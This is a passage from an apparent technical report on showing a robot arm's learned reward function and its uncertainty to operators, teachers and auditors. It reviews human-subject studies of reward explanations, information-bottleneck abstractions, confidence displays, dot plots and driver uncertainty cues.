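The vehicle displays explained plans. A display for the coffee arm could also explain the reward function behind the plan, and its designer has to decide how much of that function to show. A screen can fit four weights, but if there are forty, the operator might do better with a summary or a few sample paths. Researchers have compared these options, but for reward functions that the software knew exactly. Their results show how much detail people can use, but applying them to uncertain rewards requires inference.

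### Six ways to explain a reward function

Sanneman and Shah distinguish options that describe features and weights from those that show behaviour. The table applies their list to the coffee arm.

| | Explanation | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Full reward function | All four features and their weights |
| | Subset of features | The two features with the largest weights |
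| | Abstraction | One weight for "keeping clear of things" and one for "handling the cup" |
| **Behaviour** | Demonstrations | The best and the worst path across the table |
| | Policy summary | What the arm does at the few moments when a wrong move would lose the most reward |
| | Reward decomposition | How much each feature adds to or takes from the reward of each possible move |

People may struggle to think about many weights at once, and even someone who understands every weight may be unable to work out what the arm will do. Watching a path is easier, but many sets of weights could have produced it. Sanneman and Shah predicted that describing the weights would work better in simple settings and showing behaviour in complex ones.

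*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the results. As the number of features grew, workload rose and understanding fell. But giving people the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features, and abstractions supported understanding better than the remaining methods. Both methods describe weights, so the prediction about complex settings failed, at least where complexity means more features.

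Full or nearly full information about the reward function was associated with higher workload. When the reward function was complex, abstractions were associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) describes the same trade-off across a series of experiments and adds that an abstraction has to suit the task, the situation and the user. For example, "keeping clear of things" may be a good summary for an operator who dislikes any near miss, but it is a bad one for an operator who has just bought a laptop and wants to know about the laptop in particular.

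For an arm whose learned reward has four weights, these results support showing all of them to a teacher or an auditor, who has time to read them. Someone approving several paths a minute probably needs the abstraction.

### When an addition saves work

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants predicted what a computer-controlled tank would attack at each of 14 decisions, then saw what it did. Along with the tank's action, one group saw bars that split the expected future score of each option into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Another group saw heat maps of the objects that most affected those expected scores. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither.

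Only the group shown both the bars and the heat maps described the tank's decision-making significantly better than the group shown neither. It also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations it predicted the tank's next move worse than all the other groups. The amount of material may be part of the reason, since the software computed 35 heat maps per option, five for each of the six bars and five for their total.

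The tank's reward estimates came from neural networks, one for each type of reward, so a designer can show such bars even without a list of weights. But the designers had to define the six types before training. A network trained only on choices between whole paths would not provide this breakdown.

Showing one extra number had the opposite effect in an experiment reported in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, chose between pairs of reward functions. They were trying to match a domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs of a small grid game. The researchers generated this ranking from the game's own measure of success. In one condition, participants saw only the reward functions. In another, they also saw a score for how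 well each function's ranking of the runs agreed with the expert's.

If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the number of pairs. In the researchers' example of a self-driving car, a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The function ranks the other five of the six pairs correctly, so its score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

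| | Reward functions only | With score | With score and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Chose the function that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |

The chart comparing the two rankings run by run added little to the results. Three participants who had chosen perfectly without help took longer with it. Even so, 73% liked the version with the chart best, and a few found the score alone too condensed. The study was small, and it didn't count the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

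The score replaced a comparison that participants would otherwise have made by hand, while the bars and heat maps gave people more to interpret. Whether a display saves people work or adds to it may matter more than the number of items on the screen. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 people working with an optimisation program, found that adding explanations also reduced mental demand.

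### Measuring a simplification

Until recently, people designed abstractions, or simplified displays of the reward, by hand. Sanneman and colleagues generated them automatically and measured the complexity and distortion of each. Complexity is the number of bits an abstraction keeps about the features. Distortion is the average error someone would make in predicting the reward from it.

Suppose the coffee table is a grid of 16 squares, with the laptop along the left edge. Carrying the cup over a square earns a reward that depends only on the column:

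| Column 1 (by the laptop) | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A complete display would put a number on each of the 16 squares. A simpler one colours the left and right halves differently and shows the average reward for each, −0.75 or 0.75. Every square's true reward differs from its half's average by 0.25, so the distortion, which is the mean squared error, is 0.25², or 0.0625. The complexity is 1 bit, because there are two colours and each covers half the squares.

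With four regions, one for each column, the complexity is 2 bits and the distortion is zero. Identifying the exact square would take 4 bits, but the extra 2 bits give only the row, which does not affect the reward.

Complexity is the mutual information I(X;Z), where X is the square and Z is the region the display assigns to it. If all the squares are equally common and each belongs to one region, a display with n equal regions has a complexity of log₂ n bits. The same number of uneven regions gives a lower complexity. For example, a display that marks one square and leaves the other 15 plain has a complexity of only 0.34 bits. Complexity measures how finely the display separates situations, not how many words or colours are on the screen. Similarly, "crimson" conveys more about a colour than "red" does, though each is a single word.

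The method for choosing the regions is called the information bottleneck. It looks for the display that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

where Y is the reward. The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits the display keeps about the reward, and β is the penalty for each bit of complexity.

| Display | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
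| Left and right halves | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Four columns | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Top and bottom halves | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Four rows | 2 | 0 | 0.625 |
| All 16 squares | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With β at 0.5, the four columns score highest, at 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The left and right halves score 0.5, and the complete display scores 0. The four rows score −1 because they use 2 bits on irrelevant information.

Informativeness does not account for how far apart two rewards are. A display that merged column 1 with column 4 and column 2 with column 3 would also keep 1 bit about the reward. But both of its regions would average zero, so its distortion would be 0.625, as bad as showing nothing. Sanneman and colleagues therefore judged their displays by distortion.

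A designer could also add a penalty for each bit to the distortion and choose the display with the lowest total. At a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the two halves total 0.16 and the four columns 0.20, so the coarser display is better. At 0.05 per bit, the totals are 0.11 and 0.10, so the finer one is better.

### Two tests of understanding

Sanneman and colleagues used two tests to find out whether people understood a display. One reason for using both, given in Sanneman's thesis, is that a statistical analysis of measures of agreement between people and machines found two separate components, one for features and weights and one for behaviour.

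In the feature-ranking test, people put features in order of importance. The scorer splits that order into pairs ("the person matters more than the laptop") and does the same with the true order. The score is the number of pairs that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose the true order for the coffee arm is uprightness, person, laptop, height, and an operator swaps the person and the laptop. Each order contains six pairs. Five pairs appear in both lists and seven appear in at least one, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

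The best-demonstration test asks people to show the best behaviour they can, given what they have learned from the display. The score is

1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's path) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

Suppose the cup has to travel from the top edge of the gridded table to the bottom in a single column. The best path is column 4, which earns 4, and the worst is column 1, which earns −4. An operator who picks column 3 earns 2 and scores 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

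If the display shows left and right halves, columns 3 and 4 look the same, so an operator would have to guess between them and would score 0.875 on average. If it shows top and bottom halves, all four columns look the same and the average score is 0.5, though a quarter of operators would score a perfect 1 by luck.

### What people understood in the grid tasks

Sanneman and colleagues recruited 51 people online for a navigation task and excluded six for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. Participants had to find the most rewarding route across a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and 1. In the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth 1 and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it. The other grid had random rewards. Each person saw one simplified map of each grid, then took both tests and rated their workload.

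The maps had between one and eight regions. To separate complexity from distortion, the researchers based some maps on the true rewards and others on a square's horizontal or vertical position. A map of vertical strips can have as many regions as a good map and still predict the reward badly.

| Correlation | Random grid | Manhattan grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
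| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |

Every correlation except the last was statistically significant. The very strong ones for feature ranking are less convincing because they were partly built in. A coarse map was bound to lower the scores, since nobody can tell from the map which of two squares is better if they have the same colour. The best-demonstration result is more convincing because people had to turn the map into a route. The fitted line for both grids together falls from a score of about 1 with no distortion to about 0.5 at a distortion of 0.23, the Manhattan grid's distortion when the map is a single flat colour.

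The workload result for the Manhattan grid is inconclusive. With 45 people, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with no link between complexity and workload, or with one almost as strong as in the random grid. The link was significant when the researchers analysed both grids together and allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others. Each additional bit of complexity went with about 34 more points of workload, on top of a base of about 80. Doubling the number of equal-sized regions adds one bit, so the predicted increase in workload is the same from one region to two as from four to eight.

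Participants read the map with no time limit and nothing else to watch. An operator supervising a moving arm might find the same amount of detail much harder to use.

### Where the link to behaviour failed

The second task replaced squares with 122 colours. In one version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it. In the other, the researchers divided the blue scale into eight bands and gave neighbouring bands very different rewards, so two almost identical blues could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. Participants saw a simplified reward map of the whole colour chart, then planned a route through a separate grid to collect the most valuable colours. The researchers excluded two of the 47 participants.

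Feature ranking again got worse as distortion rose, though the correlations were weaker, at −0.47 for the smooth version and −0.40 for the banded one. Complexity correlated with workload at 0.24 and 0.18, but the link was significant only when the researchers analysed both versions together. Distortion had no significant link with the best-demonstration score in either version or in the joint analysis.

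One explanation is luck, since some people found the best route with a map that gave them no useful information, as with the top and bottom halves of the coffee table. The other is that participants had to look up each colour on the chart and apply its reward to the route, whereas in the first task the reward map lay directly on the grid they were crossing. That explanation, like the nuclear simulator experiments, supports putting the information where the operator is already looking.

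The colour task was also more tiring at every level of detail. Its fitted line starts at 156 points for a map with a single region, more than the 147 points predicted for a four-region map in the first task. The tasks and the people were different, but the gap is large enough to show that bits alone don't determine workload. Workload also depends on how hard it is to read the display and apply it to the task.

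Sanneman and colleagues suggest starting from the highest acceptable workload, finding the complexity it allows, and then minimising distortion at that complexity. If the limit were 150 points, the line for the navigation task would allow 2.1 bits, or about four regions of equal size. The line for the colour task would allow no complexity at that limit, so a designer would have to measure how workload varies with complexity for the actual interface. The relationship may not be a straight line, because, as they point out, an extremely simple display might be harder to interpret and so increase workload.

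### Simplifying an uncertain reward

These displays all simplified a known reward and showed no uncertainty. Sanneman and colleagues mention that abstractions might also explain uncertainty about decisions, but they did not test this. We can therefore only infer how their method would apply to a posterior.

A simplified map of the average reward function would hide the uncertainty, just as the arm's movements do. To show it, the method would have to group the candidate reward functions instead of the squares on the table.

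It would also need a better measure of error, because low distortion doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a display of the gridded table has one region for column 4 and another for everything else. It keeps only 0.81 bits, and its distortion is 0.29, nearly five times that of a display split into left and right halves. Yet it leads every operator to the best column, while operators using the halves have to guess between two columns. Its large errors are all in columns that the cup should avoid.

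This suggests merging candidates that recommend the same action. In the original example, the fast route's reward is 1 − w, where w is the laptop weight, and the slow route's is 0. After one answer, there is a 16% chance that w is 0 and the fast route is better. If w is 1 or 3, the slow route is at least as good. An operator approving the slow route could therefore see one group with a probability of 84% instead of two candidates with 30% and 53%. This reduces the complexity from 1.43 bits to 0.64 and removes nothing relevant to the choice of route.

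The right groups depend on the decision, though. If the table is longer and the fast route gains 2 instead of 1, its reward is 2 − w. The posterior hasn't changed, but the fast route is now better for both w = 0 and w = 1.

| | Fast route gains 1 | Fast route gains 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates favouring the fast route | w = 0 (16%) | w = 0 and w = 1 (47%) |
| Candidates for which the slow route is at least as good | w = 1 and w = 3 (84%) | w = 3 (53%) |
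| Average reward of the fast route | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| What the arm does | Takes the slow route | Takes the fast route |
| Value of a perfect answer | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The right-hand column shows why probabilities alone can mislead an operator. The arm takes the fast route despite a 53% chance that the operator would be better off with the slow one, because the fast route would gain 1.35 on average if it is the right choice and lose only 1 if it is wrong. An operator who saw "53% slow" as the arm set off on the fast route might reasonably conclude that the arm had malfunctioned. A merged display therefore has to show both how likely each group is and how much is at stake in it.

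Merging also discards information that matters for other decisions. Muslimani and colleagues note that two reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour but rank other behaviours differently. In our example, w = 1 and w = 3 can be merged for the short table, but they lead to different routes on the long one. A teacher preparing the arm for both tables needs to see all three candidates separately, because no two give the same routes on both tables. To find the groups, the software could list the situations the arm is likely to meet, work out the best route in each one for every sampled set of weights, and merge only the samples whose routes match in every situation. If that left too many groups, it could also merge those where taking the wrong group's route would lose very little.

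Each group needs a label that the operator can recognise and correct. "53% chance that the laptop matters a lot to you" is better than "Slow route preferred, 53%" because it identifies the preference behind the arm's conclusion. No label can cover a preference that all the candidates leave out, such as keeping coffee away from papers, so the operator also needs a way to say that something else matters.

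## Choosing between numbers, graphs and words

If the coffee arm's screen shows only "84% confident" after the operator's first answer, the operator has to guess what the figure refers to. It is the chance that the slow route is at least as good for them as the fast one, but they could easily mistake it for the chance that the laptop matters a great deal (53%) or the chance that they would pick the slow route next time (67%).

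A percentage is one of several ways to show an estimate, and each leaves the operator something different to work out.

| Form | Example for the coffee arm | What the operator must work out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "84%" | What the figure refers to, and whether it is high enough for this decision | 85% and 99% may both seem to mean "very likely" |
| Error bar | A line from 0.7 to 3.1 on a scale of laptop weights | How much probability lies outside the bar | Readers take its ends for the lowest and highest possible values |
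| Set of options | "Slow route or fast route?" | Which one they want, and whether a better one is missing | Options of equal size can look equally likely |
| Dot plot | 20 dots, 3 of them favouring the fast route | How many dots lie on each side | With too many dots, people stop counting |
| Phrase | "You probably mind coffee near the laptop" | How likely "probably" is | Different people read the same word differently |
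| Colour | A red patch beside the laptop | Which level the colour stands for | Doubt can look like danger |
| Vibration | A buzz on the supervisor's wrist | Where to look, and why | It gives no reason |

Most of the evidence on these forms comes from film recommendations, bus forecasts and cars. Film recommendations are the closest to reward learning because the software also predicts what somebody likes.

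### Confidence in a recommendation

McNee, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Confidence Displays and Training in Recommender Systems*, added a confidence display to MovieLens, a website that suggests films based on users' ratings. *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations* (Shani, Rokach and colleagues, 2013) reports that one die beside a film meant low risk and two meant high risk, and that a film counted as risky if only a handful of people had rated it. Participants looked for risky films when the situation called for taking a risk and avoided them when it called for avoiding one. When it called for neither, they asked for more information about the risky films but tended not to choose them.

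People did not treat low confidence only as a drawback. A film with few ratings may be a favourite, and a route the coffee arm has little evidence about may be the one its operator would like best.

Newcomers to the site were less likely than experienced users to notice or understand the dice, and a little training helped people use them. But training experienced users greatly reduced their satisfaction with the whole system. Perhaps they learned that many recommendations from a service they had relied on for years were guesses, in which case their lower opinion may have been more accurate. Shani and colleagues report that trained users valued the display more and thought the recommendations more accurate when it appeared, so the training did not simply turn people against it.

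In their first study, Shani and colleagues showed 32 engineering students song recommendations with eleven confidence displays. The students said whether the system was confident, and how confident. They did best with an arrow pointing up or down and with a fuel gauge. They did worst with a row of five stars in which shading marked a range, such as 2.5 to 4.5. The researchers suspect that this display looked too much like an ordinary star rating.

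Operators can confuse how much someone will like a thing with how sure the system is. A system can be 99% confident that someone will give one film three stars and only 10% confident that they will give another five. The coffee arm's display could cause the same confusion if it showed "laptop" with four dots out of five, because the operator couldn't tell whether the dots meant how much the laptop matters or how much evidence the arm has about it.

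Students shown a fuel gauge could read off roughly how confident the system was, but until they had an explanation they had trouble deciding whether that level counted as "confident". With a traffic light, they could tell whether the system was confident but had trouble judging how confident it was. An operator who only has to decide whether to intervene may therefore do better with two or three levels, while one comparing several estimates needs a scale.

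### Why confidence may not improve decisions

The second study tested whether the displays helped people judge recommendations. About 160 volunteers, mostly students, made 10,945 judgements about whether sets of tags suited a photograph or whether two films were related. The researchers set the confidence themselves, giving good recommendations high confidence and bad ones low confidence, except in 10% of queries, where a bad recommendation got high confidence.

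Although the display was usually right, it did not significantly improve accuracy. The star range made people slightly worse at judging tags. People took more than 30 seconds to recognise a good set of tags with any of the displays, and less than 25 seconds without one. Afterwards, 42% said the displays had not helped, 36% said they had helped somewhat and 22% said they had helped.

One likely reason is that people could see for themselves whether "beach" suited a picture of the shore. Shani and colleagues suggest that showing confidence might be more useful for things like hotels, which people can't judge until they have stayed in them. An operator approving a path past their own laptop is more like the person judging the picture, provided they have noticed the laptop.

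A calculation shows when confidence can improve the joint result. Suppose a system gives advice in 100 cases. It marks 60 as "confident" and gets 90% of those right. It marks the other 40 as "unsure" and gets 65% of those right. Someone who follows all the advice is right 80 times. Someone who reads the display perfectly might follow the confident advice and decide the 40 unsure cases alone.

| Person's own accuracy in the "unsure" cases | Right decisions out of 100 |
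|---|---|
| 50% | 74 |
| 65% | 80 |
| 95% | 92 |

The display is equally accurate in every row, but it helps only if the operator knows more than the system in the cases where the system is unsure. Operators usually do when the preference is their own. If the laptop belongs to a colleague, however, they could do worse than if they had always followed the system.

Stated confidence can also change people's answers when it is wrong. When a bad recommendation carried high confidence, more people rated it as relevant, and the number who answered "don't know" fell by almost the same amount. So the display seems mainly to have swayed people who were undecided. It influenced people who saw confidence displays from the start more than those who judged without them for the first half of the study. Operators might also benefit from judging some of the arm's paths before they see its confidence. The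 study was short, though, and Shani and colleagues expect that people would come to dislike a real system whose confidence was often wrong.

This influence is a bigger problem when the system learns from the answers. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) found that people tend to shift their ratings towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it is accurate. If the operator who finds the two coffee routes equally good picks each one ten times, the software gives a probability of under 1% to w = 3, the value at which the laptop matters a great deal. If a displayed forecast of "slow" had changed four of the fast picks to slow, that probability would be 34%, and with five it would be 79%, because the software would count the effect of its own forecast as a preference.

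People in the same study could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, but an honest forecast contains no manipulation for them to detect. It is safest to ask for the operator's choice before showing the forecast.

### Dots, curves and sentences at the bus stop

Film recommendations only show how people react to a confidence level, whereas bus forecasts test whether people can use a whole range of possibilities. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked 408 people online to decide when to leave for a bus. Each person made up to 40 decisions using one of ten displays, and saw the result after each decision.

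People earned or lost coins through their decisions, and the researchers converted the coins into money. In one scenario, people gained 8 coins for each minute they stayed at home watching television and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. The researchers compared the average payoff of each decision with that of the best possible one, so that a bus arriving at a lucky time would not make a bad decision look good.

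The most successful display was a quantile dot plot. To draw one, the software picks 50 equally likely bus arrival times from the forecast and stacks a dot at each, so every dot stands for a 2% chance. Someone who can accept a 10% risk of missing the bus counts five dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time the fifth dot marks.

By the end, people who saw 50 dots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible payoff. That was 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time, with a 95% interval of 2 to 8 points. The average improved only modestly because people did fairly well without seeing the uncertainty, but decisions made with the dots also varied less, so fewer were really bad.

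Sentences gave inconsistent results. People who read that the bus had an 85% chance of arriving at a given time or later did little better than those with no uncertainty information, while sentences based on 60% or 99% worked nearly as well as a plot with 20 dots. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may take 85% and 99% to mean much the same thing. A sentence also gives only one probability, which may not suit the decision. An operator who would accept a 15% risk of spilling coffee on a bare table might want a 1% risk for a laptop, and they can't learn from a sentence about 85% how to reduce the risk that far.

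Words such as "likely" are even less precise. Fernandes and colleagues cite research showing that people interpret the same phrase differently and that its meaning shifts with the context. One operator could read "You probably mind" as 55% and another as 90%. Some specialists in science communication still prefer words because they seem less demanding.

One of the better displays was a falling curve that showed the chance of still catching the bus at each time. It did almost as well as the dots, although earlier researchers had thought such curves too confusing for the public. Travellers can find a time on the axis and read off the chance they want to know.

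Fernandes and colleagues also describe an earlier test of how well people could read probabilities from displays for the same bus app. People's estimates were about 1.15 times as precise with dots as with a smooth density curve, whose height shows how likely each arrival time is. The advantage disappeared when a small screen showed too many dots. People still found the smooth curve more attractive.

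Two details of the bus experiment matter for a preference display. First, people learned from results, and their decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 points over the 40 trials. The coffee operator would get much less feedback, because an unnecessary detour round the laptop looks the same as a necessary one. Second, people in early trials treated the app's "late" labels as a sign of uncertainty, although the forecasts already took lateness into account, so the researchers removed the labels. Operators of the coffee arm could similarly misread any unexplained mark, such as a timestamp or a flashing icon.

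### Effort and memory

People may find a plot of 50 dots easier than a single line, even though it looks like more work. In *Examining Effort in 1D Uncertainty Communication Using Individual Differences in Working Memory*, Castro, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2021) compared dot plots and density curves with intervals, sentences and plots of the average alone. They measured workload with NASA-TLX and tested each person's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else.

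People judged more accurately and with less effort when they used the dots and the density curves. When they described how they had decided, those who saw the whole distribution were more likely to mention taking the uncertainty into account. Readers who see only a summary have to imagine the possibilities it leaves out or ignore them.

Readers with high working-memory capacity were more accurate with dots than with a curve and found dots less effortful, while those with low capacity did equally well with both. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) also found that people with low and high capacity rated time pressure and frustration differently when probability problems came with a picture alone. Designers should therefore test a display on a range of operators, not only on the engineers who built it.

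### Error bars, averages and animations

Error bars may be more dangerous because they are familiar from scientific charts. *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections* tested several ways to show forecasts from a group of models. Dot plots did best on almost every measure. But when one version added error bars based on the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, people struggled to answer questions about the lowest and highest forecasts. The chart did not show those values, and fewer than 10% of participants realised this. Participants remained fairly confident even though they were less accurate.

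The coffee posterior shows how much such a bar can hide. The laptop weight has a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so the bar runs from about 0.7 to 3.1. It leaves out w = 0, which has a 16% chance of being right and is the only value at which the arm is choosing the wrong route. The bar also extends past 3, the highest value the software considers, and its midpoint matches none of the three candidate weights.

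Marking the average causes a milder problem in other displays. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four kinds of uncertainty graphic with and without the average marked. They warn that people may overlook the uncertainty and treat the distance between two averages as the size of the difference. That distance depends on the scale of the chart, so a gap of 0.9 between the rewards of two coffee routes could fill the screen or be barely visible. However, adding averages biased people's estimates and decisions only slightly, and also marking the most likely arrival time made little difference in the bus researchers' pilot tests. A display that shows uncertainty can probably also mark the average for operators who want a quick answer.

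With animation, the viewer doesn't have to read a chart. The software draws one possible outcome after another, and the viewer gets a sense of how often each occurs. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* found an advantage for this method when people judged how reliably one quantity was larger than another, which is much like judging whether the slow route beats the fast one. The coffee display could draw the best route for one candidate reward function after another. However, operators may not watch long enough. With a 16% chance of the fast route, an operator who glances at five frames has about a 41% chance of seeing only the slow route and concluding that there is no doubt.

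### Hearts, faces and vibrating belts

A driver in a partly automated car has even less time to read a chart. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes a 2013 experiment in which Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a simple drawing of an uncertain face whenever the situation was unclear. The drivers kept a longer time to collision, or the time before a crash if nobody changes speed or direction. A face can show whether a car is sure or unsure, but Kunze and colleagues argue that people find it hard to read several degrees of doubt from a face.

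One study showed a self-driving car's uncertainty as a heartbeat. In a simulator, 34 people solved visual puzzles on a tablet while the car drove itself at 70 miles an hour through changing fog. A comparison group had no uncertainty display. The others saw an animated heart with a number beside it, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. Near the end of the 20-minute drive, the car asked the person to take over, 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

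| | No display | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Sharpest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Time until the driver reacted | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds (not a significant difference) |

People shown the heartbeat took over more safely, though they didn't react significantly faster. They were probably following the traffic better, since they also answered more questions about it correctly when the researchers paused the simulation. Both groups could see the fog, but only the heartbeat group's trust fell as it thickened. So showing uncertainty can be useful even when people can already see its cause, perhaps because the display prompts them to look up.

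But people had to keep checking the heart. They spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover, reported more effort and solved fewer puzzles, even in clear air. Kunze and colleagues cite another experiment, by Helldin and others, in which drivers saw uncertainty as seven bars. Those drivers spent longer on other tasks than drivers without the bars, but took over faster. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show that bars are better than a heart, but they show that an uncertainty display need not take time away from other tasks.

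One remedy is to put the information where the driver should be looking anyway. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) examines three head-up display designs meant to draw the driver's eyes back to the road. Another remedy is to use touch. In *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), people in a driving simulator wore a belt with 16 small motors. When another vehicle approached, the belt vibrated on the side it was coming from, and more strongly as a collision got closer. If the car's sensors could not detect which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions once a second.

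The belt conveyed urgency through the strength of its vibration and uncertainty through the vibration's movement. If it had vibrated more weakly when the sensor readings were uncertain, an uncertain but imminent danger would have felt like a distant one. Drivers performed better with the sweeping signal than with a version that stayed silent until the car's confidence was high enough. In poor visibility, they accepted the sweeping signal about as well as one that always gave the exact direction.

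A traffic-light colour scheme lacks that separation. Shani and colleagues note that a red light suggests a choice is forbidden, not merely uncertain. The coffee arm could use colour for how much harm a spill would do and a dashed line for doubt about the operator's preference. A supervisor would then see that dashed red sections need immediate attention, while dashed green ones can wait. Touch has a narrower use, because a buzz could make the supervisor look at the arm but couldn't show that the doubt concerns the laptop.

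### The coffee posterior in three forms

The live supervisor, who has a few seconds, needs a short phrase on the planned path, at the point where the arm turns away from the laptop:

> Going round the laptop. Not sure you mind.

The phrase names the preference so that the supervisor knows what to look at. It doesn't give a probability, because they have no time to use one. On this table, the slow route can only lose them time, so the message doesn't need an alarm.

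An operator approving single paths has time for one number, as long as the display makes clear what the number refers to and what depends on it:

> Slow route: 10 seconds longer. There is about 1 chance in 6 that you would rather save the time.

Below this, the operator could choose "slow route", "fast route" or "something else matters". Since they have already seen the forecast, the software should not count their click as new evidence about the laptop.

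A teacher or an auditor can use the whole posterior. In this dot plot, each dot stands for a 5% chance, and its row shows how much better or worse the fast route would be for the operator.

| Fast route compared with slow route | What that would mean | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 better | The laptop doesn't matter | ● ● ● |
| Equal | The laptop matters as much as the time saved | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 2 worse | The laptop matters three times as much as the time saved | ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● |

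The dots can also show why the arm takes the fast route on the longer table, where that route gains 2. The rows there become "2 better", "1 better" and "1 worse". The nine dots favouring the fast route add up to a gain of 12, and the eleven favouring the slow route add up to a loss of 11. The bus experiment suggests that people can learn to count dots, but it didn't test whether they would also add up the gains and losses, so the display should probably show both totals.

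The middle column matters most to a teacher because it shows which preference they could clarify. An auditor would also want to know how many answers the dots are based on, to judge how much the pattern still reflects the designer's starting probabilities.

For the real arm, the software can draw the same plot from 1,000 sampled sets of weights. It calculates the difference in reward between the two routes for each set, sorts the differences, and draws a dot for every fiftieth one, starting with the twenty-fifth. The operator sees 20 dots on a single scale, however many weights the reward function has.

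## Telling a person who teaches the system what it is unsure of

A teacher who sees that dot plot can respond by giving the coffee arm another demonstration or answering another question. How much the extra teaching helps seems to depend on what the display shows. In one experiment, people who saw a learning program's uncertainty as a bar on a graph gave it far more feedback, but it learned no better. In two smaller experiments, people were told which feature was uncertain, and the learned reward functions improved.

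### A bar that people tried to shrink

Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, had volunteers train a program to play Tetris. The program started with no built-in goal. Trainers pressed one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove, and could press repeatedly for emphasis. The program used these presses to learn to predict approval from 46 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. It then placed each piece where it predicted the most approval. The predictor is a learned preference model, trained on ratings instead of comparisons.

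The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed the 51 who trained a program properly. Participants could train as often as they liked for a week. One group of 16 saw only the game. Another 19 also saw a bar graph of the program's uncertainty about each piece, on an axis marked only "high" and "low". The other 16 saw a similar graph of the lines the program had cleared in each game.

The uncertainty measure was simple. It compared the current board with the boards on which the trainer had already given feedback, and combined the distances to the three most similar ones:

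U = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

If those distances are 2, 4 and 6, the bar is at 3.2. A single key press adds the current board to the list, at a distance of 0. The nearest three distances are then 0, 2 and 4, and the bar drops to 1.2, whether the trainer approved, disapproved or hit the wrong key. The bar therefore measures how much of the game the feedback has covered, not whether the feedback is consistent or sensible.

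In their first report of the experiment, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues expected the bars to draw feedback to the boards that most needed it, and so to produce a better player. The middle three rows of the table give each group's average as a multiple of the average for the group without a graph.

| | No graph | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
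|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Time spent training | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Feedback key presses | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Lines cleared per game afterwards | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

People with the uncertainty graph gave 3.9 times as much feedback as people with no graph, and their programs cleared 30% fewer lines. Per piece, they pressed the keys about 1.4 times as often as people with no graph, while people with the performance graph pressed them about 0.3 times as often.

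The increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in lines cleared were not (p = 0.24 for the uncertainty graph and 0.27 for the performance graph, each against no graph). The programs' performance varied too much within each group for groups of this size to show a difference. Li and colleagues describe performance with the uncertainty graph as "substantially" worse, a stronger claim than their tests support. The safer conclusion is that nearly four times the feedback brought no detectable benefit, even though the display was meant to make teaching more effective.

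### What the extra feedback was for

Li and colleagues explain the result with the management saying "you get what you measure". Trainers tried to improve whichever score they saw, performance or uncertainty, and those who saw the uncertainty score did so even where they had no real opinion about the move.

Some of the evidence comes from which boards people gave feedback on. For roughly the first 300 pieces, the three groups responded to similar boards. After that, the uncertainty group responded to a much wider range, including many boards where the stack was high in the middle and low at the sides. Some people in that group kept their feedback more focused, and they ended up with better players.

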